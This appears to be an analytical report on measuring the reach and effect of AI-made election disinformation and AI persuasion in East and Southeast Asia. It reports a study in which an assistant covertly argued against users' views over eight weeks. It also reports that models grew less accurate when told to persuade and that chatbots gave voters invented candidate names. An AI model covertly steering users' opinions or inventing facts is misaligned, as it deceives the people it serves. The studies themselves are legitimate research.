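GIJN concluded that Taiwan's media, election authorities and fact-checkers largely repelled the wave of disinformation, partly by warning voters about it in advance. The Thomson Foundation's study, by Hung and colleagues, likewise credited the law, cooperation with platforms and civil society. Its documents and its interviews at five news organisations are good evidence of what people did but weaker evidence that it worked, because many came from organisations describing their own efforts. But it also criticised commercial broadcasters, which it found struggled more than public ones because of political bias and the pursuit of profit.

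The rumours might have faded without any fact-checks. Hou Yu-ih and Ko Wen-je had both accepted defeat, so their supporters had no candidate leading a challenge to the result. Many online rumours also lose their audience within days. To show that the corrections helped, researchers would need to compare people who saw them with similar people who did not, or rumours corrected early with equally popular ones corrected late.

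South Korea's local elections of 3 June 2026 suggest that the spread of false claims depends heavily on how well an election is run. Ballots ran out at 50 of about 14,300 polling stations, and some people could not vote. By the early hours of 4 June, Taiwanese social media users were claiming that Chinese voters had pushed turnout to 130 per cent, although the official figure was 61 per cent. The Taiwan FactCheck Center and another group, MyGoPen, had published ten checks on the controversy by 12 June (Ho and Chen, 2026, *From 130% Turnout to Chinese Interference*). One post claiming that a Chinese man had disguised himself as a South Korean police officer got nearly 45,000 likes. The person who first uploaded the video admitted that the officer was real, but many Taiwanese viewers never saw the correction.

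Small protests continued in South Korea even though officials had found no evidence of fraud. Fact-checkers could show that a photograph was cropped or that a turnout figure was impossible, but they could not deny that voters had gone home without a ballot. Fact-checkers in Taiwan had a much easier case to make in 2024, because the count had gone well and the losers had conceded.

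## Measuring exposure and belief

The post about a Chinese man disguised as a South Korean police officer got nearly 45,000 likes in Taiwan. That number doesn't show how many people saw the post, because most viewers don't press the like button, or how many believed it, because people also like posts they find funny.

Suppose someone makes a fake video and other accounts post a hundred copies. The copies collect 50,000 views from 20,000 people, since some people watch more than once. A few weeks later 6,000 of those people remember the video, and 1,500 think it was real. A news story could accurately report any of these five numbers, and how important the video seemed to readers would depend heavily on which one it used.

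### The security bureau's 2.5 million items

In October 2026, Taiwan's National Security Bureau told legislators that China had spread more than 2.5 million pieces of disputed or false information online between January and September. Lee (2026), in *Taiwan security agency flags rise in Chinese disinformation ahead of local elections*, reports that this was about 48 per cent more than the 1.69 million pieces in the same months of 2025. The items dealt with energy, food security, defence and particular candidates.

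三立新聞網's *中共操認知戰介選！國安局示警：「臉書飆近7成、Threads翻倍」成主戰場* calls the 2.5 million items "disputed messages", which could include a true but one-sided article about power cuts. Without the National Security Bureau's criteria, nobody can tell how many of them were untrue.

The total also depends on how thoroughly the bureau searched, as the NEC's totals did in South Korea. Facebook accounted for nearly 70 per cent of the items, and Threads' share doubled. Chinese operators may have moved to Threads, or the bureau may have started watching it more closely.

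The number of duplicates is also unknown. If each text appeared a hundred times on average, 2.5 million items would come from only 25,000 texts. Language models make duplicates harder to count, because an operator can use a model to reword one claim a hundred ways, and each version will look like a separate item.

The bureau reported that China had expanded its use of AI, but its totals don't separate AI-made items from the rest. Other Taiwanese officials recorded about 2,150 AI-generated videos before the November elections. Even if the bureau's total included all of them, they would make up less than 0.1 per cent of it. The share of AI-written text, which is much harder to spot, could be far larger.

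*2024 Taiwan Presidential Election Information Manipulation AI Observation Report* (2024) covers the week from 30 December 2023 to 6 January 2024, when its analysts collected 2,232,393 items from online communities. They attributed 41,733 of these, or 1.87 per cent, to 3,495 troll accounts, about 12 items per account. By comparison, 2.5 million items in nine months is not much more than the analysts collected in that one busy week. The troll accounts' share of what voters read may differ from 1.87 per cent, since some posts reach far more people than others. The percentage also depends on how well the analysts could recognise a troll.

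Taiwan's police count cases, so their numbers are much smaller. They took on 251 cases of election falsehoods from January to 16 November, against 173 in all of 2022, according to 中央社's *全國選舉假訊息共受理251件 直轄市長占14件* (2026). Online cases rose by 79 per cent. Village and ward chiefs featured in 78 of the 251 cases and candidates for mayor of the six largest cities in only 14, whereas the AI videos that journalists and officials counted mostly attacked national politicians. Police open a case when they learn of a falsehood and decide to pursue it, so their figures partly reflect who complains. A village chief whose neighbours have received a poison-pen letter has a strong reason to complain.

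Reports from users have a similar bias. *Misinformation swirled during Taiwan's 2024 elections, says study* (2024) describes how Herbert Chang, Austin Wang and Yu Fang analysed 140,300 election-related posts from the messaging app Line that had gone through the Cofacts fact-checking service. Nearly 11,000 of them concerned Taiwan, the United States and China. The posts are a good record of what made Line users suspicious, but they would not include a fake that raised no suspicion, however many people had seen it.

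In the campaign for Taiwan's 2024 presidential election, people saw AI-generated items less often than fakes made with traditional editing up to mid-December 2023, according to Taiwan FactCheck Center findings reported by Li. *The Real AI Race* (Wendiggensen, 2025) used AI tools to analyse footage, articles and social media posts from the whole election, and concluded that AI-generated content had little impact because few people engaged with it. Material that hardly anyone reacts to is unlikely to have moved many voters, although engagement isn't a measure of impact. The paper also found no significant Chinese AI campaign, which is hard to reconcile with the hundreds of synthetic presenter videos on YouTube unless "significant" refers to audience size.

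### From interactions to people

Those 2,150 AI videos averaged about 1,090 interactions each, for a total of 2.35 million, but a typical video may have had far fewer. Suppose 20 of the videos went viral and drew 100,000 interactions each. That would leave 350,000 interactions for the other 2,130 videos, or about 164 each. Officials could help show whether a few viral videos raised the average by publishing the median.

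The number of interactions also exceeds the number of people who interacted. Someone who likes, shares and comments on one video adds three to the total, and an operator's own accounts can add thousands. If a fifth of the interactions were automated and each real person contributed three, about 630,000 people were involved. If each contributed ten, because the same fans reacted to one video after another, the number falls to 188,000.

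Counting silent viewers, however, would raise the estimate. Most people who watch a short video do nothing else, so the audience could have been several million. Researchers therefore can't tell from the interaction total whether the videos reached 1 per cent of Taiwanese voters or a quarter of them. A platform could narrow the range by publishing the number of separate accounts in Taiwan that watched each video. Without those figures, researchers have to ask voters what they saw.

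### How many Japanese voters believed false claims

Morihiro Ogasawara, a professor at Toyo University, ran an online survey from the night of Japan's lower-house election, 8 February 2026, until 10 February. Of the 1,793 voters aged 18 to 79 who gave valid answers, 921 (51 per cent) said they had seen or heard at least one of five false claims from the campaign. The timing was good because respondents had to remember only the previous few weeks.

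News reports differ on what share of voters who encountered the false information believed it. Jiji Press puts the figure at about 80 per cent, while *Japan Survey: 65% Taken In by Fake Election Reports* (2026) puts it at more than 65 per cent.

About a quarter of all respondents had come across the claim that foreign investors were driving up apartment prices, and 89.6 per cent of that group believed it. Two other claims each had a belief rate of about 73 per cent. One was that Tetsuo Saito, then co-leader of the opposition Centrist Reform Alliance, had said some things were more important than people. The other was that abolishing the Children and Family Agency would pay for tax cuts.

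If 65 per cent was the average across all five claims, at most about half of the people who recalled the remaining two claims believed them. That is possible, but it would be a sharp drop from the other three. A simpler reading is that 65 per cent was the rate for the least believed claim and 80 per cent was the overall rate. The 80 per cent could also be the share of people who believed at least one claim they had encountered, which is always at least as high as the share who believed all of them. Neither report explains the calculation, so it is safer to say that most of those who recalled a claim believed it than to cite either number.

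Only one of the four claims that the reports name involved AI. It was the false claim that genuine footage of crowds listening to opposition candidates was AI-generated, the same mistake that Grok made about a rally in that campaign. The claims about apartment prices and the children's agency needed no technology. It would therefore be wrong to cite the 80 per cent figure as the success rate of deepfakes.

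Respondents most often said they had seen the false information on television (32.7 per cent), followed by news sites and apps (22.7 per cent) and social media (20.0 per cent). Ogasawara thought that some candidates' claims had probably spread from their speeches and posts without anyone checking them, and broadcasters can spread false claims by airing the speeches that contain them.

The survey can't show that the campaign created these beliefs. A voter who already blamed foreigners for apartment prices would say the claim was true, and might also find it familiar. To separate the campaign's effect from existing beliefs, Ogasawara would have to compare belief among people who recalled the claim with belief among similar people who did not.

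The answer options also affect measured belief. In spring 2025, Japan's communications ministry showed 2,820 people 15 false items and let those who had come across an item choose a middle answer. 客観日本's *偽・誤情報を信じた人 47.7％に 総務省調査結果* (2025) reports that 47.7 per cent of the answers were "true" or "probably true", 26.7 per cent were "false" or "probably false", and 25.6 per cent were undecided. Leaving out the undecided answers would raise the measured belief rate to 64 per cent.

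### Remembering things that never happened

People sometimes say in good faith that they have seen an item when they haven't. This false recall can happen because the claim resembles something they did see, fits what they already think, or sounds like the kind of thing that goes around before an election.

Researchers can estimate false recall by adding invented items to the list, since anyone who recognises one is mistaken. The economists Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow did this after the 2016 American presidential election. About 15 per cent of respondents recalled seeing fake headlines that had circulated, and about 14 per cent recalled ones invented for the survey, so most of the apparent exposure could have been error.

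To correct for false recall, let *r* be the share of people who recall a real item, *f* the share who recall an invented one, and *e* the share who saw the real item. If everyone who saw it remembers it, and the rest mistakenly recall it at rate *f*, then *r* = *e* + (1 − *e*) × *f*, which gives *e* = (*r* − *f*) / (1 − *f*). In Indonesia, 23.2 per cent of voters said they had come across the fake recording of Surya Paloh scolding Anies Baswedan. If 10 per cent had said the same of an invented recording, true exposure would be 14.7 per cent.

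Forgetting has the opposite effect. If half of those who heard the recording had forgotten it, the same figures would imply that 33 per cent of voters had heard it. Invented items can't correct for this, so researchers need a record of what people saw, such as browsing data from volunteers.

An experiment in Japan shows how easily people's reports of what they have seen can change. Researchers gave some participants a cognitive reflection test, a set of puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer, and told them how they had done. Chuo University's *偽・誤情報の判別に知識および認知的熟慮が及ぼす影響* (2026) reports that this group then said they had seen more of the genuine news items on a list than people who got no feedback or took no test. The test can't have changed what participants had already read, but the feedback may have made them search their memories harder or made them more willing to say yes.

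In a separate survey, the same researchers found that people who habitually think critically reported more contact with false information, perhaps because they process what they read more deeply and so remember it. If so, comparing recall between groups can mislead, because careful readers will look more exposed than careless readers who saw the same posts.

### What Indonesian voters saw and believed

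Of the four countries, Indonesia has the best evidence on belief in political deepfakes. Researchers at Singapore's ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute and the pollster Lembaga Survei Indonesia interviewed 2,020 voters face to face in November 2023, before the official campaign began, and re-interviewed 1,919 of them from 2 to 9 February 2024, near its end. Their random sample, drawn across 34 provinces, represents Indonesians with and without internet access.

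In the February round, interviewers played two deepfakes, the Paloh recording and the video of Prabowo Subianto speaking Arabic. After each, they asked whether the respondent had seen it before and whether the event had really happened.

More people believed the Arabic speech (28.2 per cent) than had seen it before (18.6 per cent), because the interviewers had just shown it to everyone. At least 9.6 per cent of respondents believed a clip that was new to them. The 28.2 per cent measures how convincing the clip was when somebody played it, not how many voters it had fooled during the campaign. If people who had seen it before believed it at the same rate as everyone else, about 5 per cent of voters had both seen it before and believed it. The same assumption gives about 4 per cent for the Paloh recording.

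| Survey | What people judged | Belief rate | Share of whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toyo University, 2026 | Five false campaign claims | About 80%, or over 65% | People who recalled a claim |
| Japan's communications ministry, 2025 | 15 false items | 47.7% | People who recalled an item, weighted by how many |
| ISEAS, 2024 | Paloh recording | 17.6% | Everyone, after hearing it |
| ISEAS, 2024 | Prabowo's Arabic speech | 28.2% | Everyone, after watching it |

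The ISEAS researchers did not include an invented video, so nobody knows how much of the recall was false. The Arabic clip was especially prone to false recall because its maker had used footage of a real speech that Prabowo gave in Indonesian at the defence ministry, and viewers who had seen the original on the news could easily recognise the pictures. Some people who had seen the clip may also have forgotten it, since Indonesia's communications ministry had listed it as a hoax by 9 November 2023, three months before the interviews. The Paloh recording was in the news more recently, in late January, when his party responded to it, but those reports may also have made people warier of it.

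Muhtadi and Wihardja used the two rounds to study how loyalty to a candidate affected people's answers. Selective exposure means that people tend to see information that favors their side, because they seek it out or because their friends share it. Selective belief means that they accept a claim more readily when it favors their side, wherever they saw it. In November, each person rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to vote for each candidate. The researchers tested whether those ratings predicted exposure and belief in February, controlling for age, sex, income, education and religion.

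The results are odds ratios. The odds of believing a clip are the number of people who believe it divided by the number who don't, and the ratio is the factor by which those odds are multiplied for each extra point of support for a candidate. A ratio of 1 means no relationship. At a ratio of 0.9, a voter who rated Anies five points higher than an otherwise similar voter would have about 0.59 (0.9⁵) times the odds of believing the clip.

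Voters who leaned towards Anies were less likely to believe that Paloh had scolded him, a statistically significant result. Supporters of Anies and Ganjar Pranowo also seemed less likely to believe the clip of Prabowo speaking Arabic, but only at an 85 per cent confidence level instead of the usual 95. Prabowo's own supporters were no more likely than others to believe it. Evidence of selective exposure was weaker still. The only clear result was that voters who leaned towards Ganjar, who tend to be more pluralist and less drawn to political Islam, were less likely to have seen the Arabic clip. Perhaps few people in their circles found it worth sharing.

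The patterns were stronger when the researchers used the February ratings instead. By that measure, Prabowo's supporters were more likely to have seen both clips and to believe the Arabic one. But these ratings are weaker evidence of causation, because people may have come to like Prabowo after watching him speak Arabic. The November ratings were meant to rule out such effects. They do so for the Paloh recording if it first appeared in January, but not entirely for the Arabic speech, which was circulating a week before the first interviews.

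Internet users were more likely to have come across the deepfakes, but no more likely to believe them. People with upper-secondary or university education were less likely to believe them than people who had not finished primary school.

Loyalty to a candidate mattered more for belief in claims unrelated to AI. About 48 per cent of voters had heard that nepotism influenced the court ruling that let President Widodo's son run for vice-president, roughly twice as many as had come across either deepfake. Of all respondents, 31 per cent believed the claim. Anies's supporters were more likely to believe it and Prabowo's less likely. The researchers suggest that the pattern may have been weaker for deepfakes because the technology was crude, and warn that better fakes could be just as polarising. The comparison is rough because respondents had been warned that some of the ordinary claims were false,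 and the nepotism claim concerned a real ruling by a court whose chief justice was the candidate's uncle.

Interviewers offered "doubtful" as the alternative to believing a deepfake, and 60 to 68 per cent of respondents chose it. That group mixes people who were sure the clip was fake with people who couldn't tell. In an experiment with 5,443 people in Japan, the United States, Germany, France and India, researchers measured hesitation separately from how accurate people thought a video was, which matters because a fake that persuades nobody can still leave people unsure what to believe. The University of Tokyo's *生成AI時代における偽誤情報流通と認知特性の解明に関する研究・調査* (2026) reports that small AI labels did little to make viewers more wary.

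### Taiwanese opinion of Lai

Austin Wang's study of Taiwan's 2024 presidential election measured belief indirectly, through ratings of Lai Ching-te. After the altered video about an illegitimate child spread widely on 9 January, his ratings fell among his rivals' supporters but not significantly overall. According to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's summary of the study, the video first appeared in November 2023, so it attracted little notice for about two months. Counting how many fakes were made would therefore have missed the important change, which was the video's spread in January.

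The two findings on Lai's ratings are compatible. If a third of the public lowered its rating by 0.3 points on a ten-point scale, the national average would fall by only 0.1, which is too small for a survey of ordinary size to distinguish from chance. Lai's supporters could also have rated him higher in response, offsetting part of the fall.

The drop resembles the selective belief found in Indonesia, since the people whose opinion of Lai fell had already opposed him. But Wang's ratings, as the foundation describes them, don't show who had watched the video. Wang also found that public interest in the rumour pulled attention away from policy. That interest doesn't show that people believed the rumour, because people also look up a story to find out whether it is false.

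### Is trust falling?

None of these surveys both tracks trust before and after an election and compares people who had encountered AI fakes with similar people who had not.

Public worry about false information is much better documented. Asia News Network's *Over 90% of Japanese concerned about misinformation, disinformation on social media affecting* (2025) reports that 91 per cent of Japanese respondents to an October 2025 Yomiuri Shimbun survey feared that false information on social media could affect election results. People can fear that others will be fooled and still trust the vote count. In the same survey, 82 per cent had high expectations of fact-checking by newspapers, broadcasters and other news outlets. That is hard to reconcile with a general collapse of trust in real media, though people may hope that journalists will check facts without trusting what they publish.

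Jiji Press' *43 Pct Used Social Media, Video Sites for Voting Decisions* (2026) reports that 42.7 per cent of voters in an exit poll at the February 2026 election said they had used social media or video sites in choosing a party, down 4.2 percentage points from July 2025. Some voters may have become more suspicious of what they saw there, but the two elections were for different houses of parliament, and the very short February campaign left voters less time to look anything up.

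Other surveys describe only a single point in time. Dentsu-ho reports that Japanese people over 50 rely more on television and newspapers, while those under 30 rely more on streaming and social media. That gap could reflect habits each generation formed long before generative AI. The communications ministry (総務省) surveyed 5,640 people in May 2026, twice as many as the year before, but according to its *ICTリテラシー実態調査* (2026), it had renewed both the sample and the content. Differences between the two years' results could therefore come from the changes to the survey.

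Distrust of elections in Indonesia varied with political loyalty. In the February 2024 interviews, held before anyone had voted, Anies's supporters were more likely than others to believe that massive, organised fraud was under way to help Prabowo win in one round. The claim drew on real complaints that the president was favouring Prabowo. If researchers had surveyed voters only after the count, they would have found the same suspicion among the losing side and could easily have blamed the deepfakes for it.

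Wang suggests that a flood of AI content could help traditional media, because people who no longer trust their feeds may return to established outlets. In Ogasawara's survey, however, belief in the false claims was highest, at 84.9 per cent, among people who had seen them on television.

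## Measuring effects on votes

Surveys of whether people believed a fake, such as those in Indonesia and Japan, can't show how many votes it changed. A voter who believes a fake may still vote as planned because she already disliked the politician it attacked. A fake can also damage a politician's reputation among people who recognise it as fake. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes an experiment in the United States and the Netherlands in which fact-checks made viewers less likely to believe the footage but did not repair the politicians' reputations.

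To measure a fake's effect on votes, a researcher would need to know how each person voted after seeing it and how the same person would have voted without seeing it. Nobody can observe the second vote, which researchers call the counterfactual, so they estimate it with a comparison group. If chance alone decides who sees the fake, those who see it and those who don't should be alike on average, and any later difference in their votes is the fake's persuasion effect.

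In a real campaign, whether people see a fake depends on their friends and the pages they follow, which also help predict how they vote. Comparing the same people before and after they see the fake doesn't solve this problem, because other things happen in the meantime. For example, in the week when an altered video of Lai Ching-te spread, voters also heard about a forged DNA test.

One shortcut for estimating a fake's effect is to simulate the election with and without it, using language models as voters. *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation* (2026) compared simulated South Korean voters with the results of five real elections. In a presidential race with five candidates, the simulated vote shares were off by an average of 13.3 percentage points, mainly because too few simulated voters chose the smaller candidates. Simulations with and without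 the fake might share that error, so the difference between them could still be informative. But this works only if the fake changes simulated votes as it would change real South Koreans' votes, and checking that would require the experiment on real voters that the simulation was meant to replace.

### What a winning margin can rule out

Even without a comparison group, researchers can use the margin of victory to calculate how large an effect would have to be to change the winner. If a share *e* of voters saw a fake and a net share *s* of those viewers switched from one leading candidate to the other, the margin changes by 2*es*, because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other.

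The share has to be net because a fake can move people in both directions. In October 2026 a mock film poster showed Taipei's KMT mayor, Chiang Wan-an, as a gun-toting hero eliminating "three evils", one of them his DPP opponent, Puma Shen. Chew reports that Chiang's campaign denied making the image and went to the police. Though flattering, the poster could easily have lost Chiang votes.

Chiang beat Shen by 8.05 points, according to Sondagio. If 40 per cent of voters saw the deepfakes of Shen, about 10 per cent of those viewers would have had to switch to Chiang for the fakes to have cost Shen the race. In Yunlin County, the DPP's Liu Chien-kuo finished 173 votes ahead of the KMT's Chang Chia-chun, so 87 people switching from one to the other would have been enough to change the result. The two candidates' vote shares imply that roughly 350,000 people cast valid votes there.

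| Share of voters who saw the fake | Viewers who had to switch in Taipei | Viewers who had to switch in Yunlin |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 1 in 400 |
| 40% | 10% | 1 in 1,600 |
| 80% | 5% | 1 in 3,200 |

The Yunlin figures could still change. The election commission confirmed Liu's victory on 4 December, but a court recount was due to begin on 7 December and could take up to 20 days. If the recount reversed the result, the commission would certify Chang within a week.

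Which material could have decided the race also depends on who won. Most of the AI videos in that campaign attacked the DPP, which won the county on the provisional count. On that count, only material that hurt Chang or helped Liu could have decided the race. The anti-DPP videos would become possible causes of the DPP's defeat if the recount put Chang ahead.

After Taiwan's 2024 election, the Friedrich Naumann Foundation (2025) wrote that AI disinformation had "failed to sway the election outcome", and ASPI judged that foreign operations probably had minimal impact on the result. What such statements imply about the size of an effect depends on the margin, so they mean different things in a race like Taipei's and a race like Yunlin's. Suppose the fakes reached 40 per cent of Taipei's voters and moved 5 per cent of those viewers from Shen to Chiang. One voter in 50 would have changed sides,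 and Shen, who lost by 8 points, would have lost by about 4 without the fakes. The fakes would have had a large effect without changing the winner.

In Yunlin, an effect on 87 voters could have changed the winner. That is about 0.025 per cent of those who cast valid votes, too small an effect for anyone to notice. By the usual formula, a random survey would need about 15 million respondents to measure a vote share that precisely, more than 40 times the number of people who voted. The lack of a visible effect there is therefore no evidence that a fake didn't matter.

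Some fakes may be meant to keep people at home. When a supporter stays at home, the candidate loses one vote but the opponent gains none, so the margin moves by only *ea*, where *a* is the net share of viewers whom the fake keeps from voting for that candidate. To account for Shen's defeat, about 20 per cent of the people who saw the fakes would have had to be Shen supporters who stayed at home because of them. In Yunlin, the winner would have changed if 174 Liu voters had stayed at home.

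A campaign can discourage people from voting without changing the margin between candidates. If doubt and disgust kept 10,000 supporters of each candidate at home, the margin would stay the same although 20,000 people had not voted. Turnout in Taiwan's six largest cities was 65.04 per cent, but that figure doesn't show how many people stayed at home because of fakes and how many would have done so anyway.

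### What persuasion experiments found

The largest recent experiments on AI persuasion tested chatbots, not deepfakes. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with one of 19 language models, and then rated it again. In the treatment group, the model argued for one side of an issue chosen from a list of 707. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

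The average persuasive chat moved opinion by 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining the most effective methods would move it by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. Models were most persuasive when told to use facts and evidence, but the same instruction also made them less accurate. The share of accurate claims made by one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 78 to 62 per cent.

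Most campaign material is closer to a leaflet than a conversation. The researchers therefore had some participants read a 200-word message written by GPT-4o. A chat with the same model moved opinion 2.94 points more, or 41 per cent, which implies that the message alone moved it by about 7 points.

The researchers also tested the forecast that AI would persuade people by tailoring messages to them. Giving the model information about a participant's views, or training it on such information, increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than 1 point. That is good evidence that personal data adds little to a chatbot's persuasive power. It doesn't show that sending everyone the same message would work as well as a chat, because even a chatbot without personal data responds to what each person writes.

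The same average shift on a scale of agreement can correspond to different numbers of changed votes. Suppose 100 people rate how likely they are to vote for a candidate, from 0 to 100. If each of them moves from 20 to 23, the average rises by 3 points and probably nobody changes their vote. If three people move from 0 to 100 and the rest stay where they are, the average also rises by 3 points, but the candidate gains three votes.

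Lin and colleagues studied candidates rather than issues. Before the 2024 election, more than 2,300 Americans each exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, according to Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025). Support for the candidate the model argued for rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100. The chats worked best on people who had opposed that candidate, and arguments about policy worked better than arguments about personality. The researchers found similar effects before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

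In Massachusetts, Lin and colleagues tested chats about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, and opinion moved by more than 10 points. People probably had weaker views on the measure than on Harris and Trump. If so, the large effects on policy questions are of little use for predicting effects in a presidential race between familiar candidates, though they may be more useful for a village chief race.

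Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured whether AI could persuade people to sign real petitions. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, a model urged participants to sign one of eight petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The researchers counted a signature only if the participant went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, the persuasive chat raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

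The methods that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and chat type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. With so few conditions, the experiments could have missed a moderate link, but the results are a reason to be wary of predicting votes from attitudes.

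Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing increased mostly among people who already did. If voting works the same way, a chatbot may be better at getting a candidate's supporters to the polls than at winning over opponents. Each extra supporter who votes adds one vote to the margin, and each convert adds two. However, a paid participant can sign a petition in a minute or two straight after the chat, whereas a voter has to go to a polling station, perhaps weeks later.

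### Attention, time and rival messages

Participants in these experiments were attentive because researchers were paying them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used a custom-built assistant for four weeks before the experiment began.

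The researchers then randomly divided them into three groups. In one group, the assistant secretly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other two groups had an ordinary assistant, but after eight weeks one of them also had a single, openly persuasive chat about basic income as part of the final survey.

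Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single open chat. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 1-point estimate runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect on that question could be zero. Hidden persuasion had a small effect on an index of three questions, about a tenth of the open chat's effect.

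One reason was that many people never encountered the hidden argument. Only a third of the group had done so after five weeks, although the researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. The researchers then added economic news and topic suggestions to the assistant, which raised the share to 60 per cent. The arguments were also brief. In a hidden-persuasion conversation, the sentences that named basic income totalled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open chat. Participants whose earlier conversations suggested they would get more of these arguments were no more persuaded than the rest.

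By the margin formula, if every voter in Taipei had used such an assistant and a net 1 per cent had switched candidates, the margin would have moved by 2 points, a quarter of Chiang's lead. With the open chat's effect of 21 points, about 19 per cent of Taipei's voters would have had to take part in such a chat to close the gap. In Yunlin, a 1 per cent effect on 8,700 users of the hidden version would have been enough to change the winner.

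These effects would probably be smaller in a real race. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few Americans have firm opinions about it, and they expect weaker persuasion in a prominent election. A company determined to influence voters could argue more forcefully than their assistant did, but users would be more likely to notice. Participants rated even this restrained assistant as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

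*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) also treats reaching people and persuading them as separate steps. In its experiment on immigration policy, a chatbot was no more persuasive than a video of a human making the case. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI was more persuasive than skilled humans, including champion debaters, when both argued by text. So a campaign's main difficulty may be getting voters to listen, since AI can already argue well.

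The effects also fade with time. A month after their chats, participants in the British experiments on 707 issues kept between 36 and 42 per cent of the change. At that rate, a chat that moved someone by 10 points a month before an election might leave a shift of about 4 points on polling day. In the experiments on candidates, about a third of the effect lasted a month. In the American and Dutch deepfake experiment, the damage to politicians had largely faded within a week.

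An experiment that measures a fake's effect an hour after viewing can exaggerate the harm of a clip released months before an election, because the effect can fade before people vote. That measurement may be the right one for a clip released the night before, since viewers have little time to get over it.

Participants in most of these experiments also heard only one side. In a campaign, rivals reply, journalists check claims and friends disagree. If two parties ran equally persuasive chatbots that reached the same number of people, each could win thousands of votes from the other, but the margin would stay almost unchanged.

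Corrections may reduce the harm from fake videos, but the evidence is mixed. In an experiment with 2,085 people, fake videos suggesting a scandal over sex, corruption or prejudice damaged an innocent politician, whether they were deepfakes or cheap fakes. A journalist's fact-check greatly reduced the damage or removed it. In the American and Dutch experiment, fact-checks did not have that effect. The type of video may explain the difference. The American and Dutch clips showed politicians making extreme statements, and a factual correction may work better against a false scandal than against clips of that kind.

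None of these persuasion experiments took place in South Korea, Taiwan, Japan or Indonesia. The British participants spent an average of nine minutes discussing an issue with a model, which is very different from a Taiwanese voter scrolling past a deepfake of Lai in a McDonald's uniform. The experiments show that AI can persuade people under favourable conditions, but we can't use them to determine the value of *s* for a particular deepfake in Taipei.

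### Asking a chatbot how to vote

A voter who asks a chatbot for advice has chosen to pay attention. *Voters using AI to choose candidates in Japan's upcoming general election* (Komine and Hamada, 2026) reports an interview with a 42-year-old company employee who asked ChatGPT about policies and the candidates in his home constituency before the lower-house election of February 2026. He sometimes suspected that it was telling him what he wanted to hear, so he told it to answer as a neutral third party. He also went to hear party leaders speak in the street, and planned to decide after listening to their pledges.

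The Yomiuri Shimbun newspaper counted 4,700 posts in January that asked Grok about the election. The count excludes private chats, so it is a poor measure of how many people sought advice. Some answers were wrong. Grok's answer about one opposition candidate listed no achievements, although the candidate had submitted a bill. When a reporter asked Google's Gemini which candidates in a Tokyo constituency were keen to support families with children, two of the four names in its answer did not belong to real candidates.

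Miyazaki and Hall (2026) studied such advice systematically in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?* They wrote 1,100 profiles of invented voters by combining two genders, urban or rural homes, Japan's 11 regional voting blocks and 25 policy conditions. In 24 conditions the voter took a left- or right-leaning position on one of 12 issues, and in the last the voter gave no opinion. Each prompt told the model to search the web and recommend one of 11 parties.

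The researchers sent these profiles to five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI in the last week of the campaign. Four models received the full set on each of seven days, and technical problems limited the fifth to five days. That makes 33 daily runs and 36,300 queries, although the researchers count each query as a synthetic voter profile.

Policy positions changed the recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, compared with 0.5 to 7 for demographic details. The 98-point swing came from a version of Grok that searched both the web and X. It never recommended the Japanese Communist Party to voters who gave no opinion, but almost always did to voters who opposed changing the constitution. It also recommended the party more than 90 per cent of the time to voters who wanted to ban corporate donations or were wary of an espionage law. But voters who wanted to scrap the consumption tax on food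 were at most 6 points more likely to get a Communist recommendation from any of the models.

Left-leaning positions led all five models to recommend the Communists, although other parties held similar views. This is more troubling than the large swings themselves, because a good voting adviser should respond to a voter's opinions. On every issue where the Communists took a left-leaning position, at least one other party, usually the Social Democrats, took the same one. On relations with China, the Communists told the Yomiuri that they neither supported nor opposed closer ties, while the Social Democrats supported them. But telling OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini that Japan should cooperate with China raised the chance of a Communist recommendation by 60 percentage points.

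When the voter gave no opinion, three of the five models recommended the governing Liberal Democratic Party in 41 to 50 per cent of their answers, and the other two usually declined to choose. The models therefore did not favour the left in general.

Miyazaki and Hall trace the convergence to the material the models can read. The Communist Party runs a fully open website that includes its newspaper, Akahata, and the models often classified Akahata as news. Many major Japanese news outlets block the programs that collect web pages for AI companies. They warn that more blocking could make chatbots rely more on party websites.

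That explanation is plausible, but other results in the paper weaken it. Both versions of Grok cited national newspapers more than any other kind of source, yet they had some of the strongest swings towards the Communists. In March the researchers repeated the test with web search turned off, and left-leaning opinions still led to Communist recommendations. The effect weakened considerably in two of the four original models but not in the others. With OpenAI's newer GPT-5.4, left-leaning positions raised the chance of a Communist recommendation by 60 points without search and 56 with it.

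Live search therefore can't be the whole cause. The models could have learned from the party's open website during training, but the study can't separate that effect from other influences.

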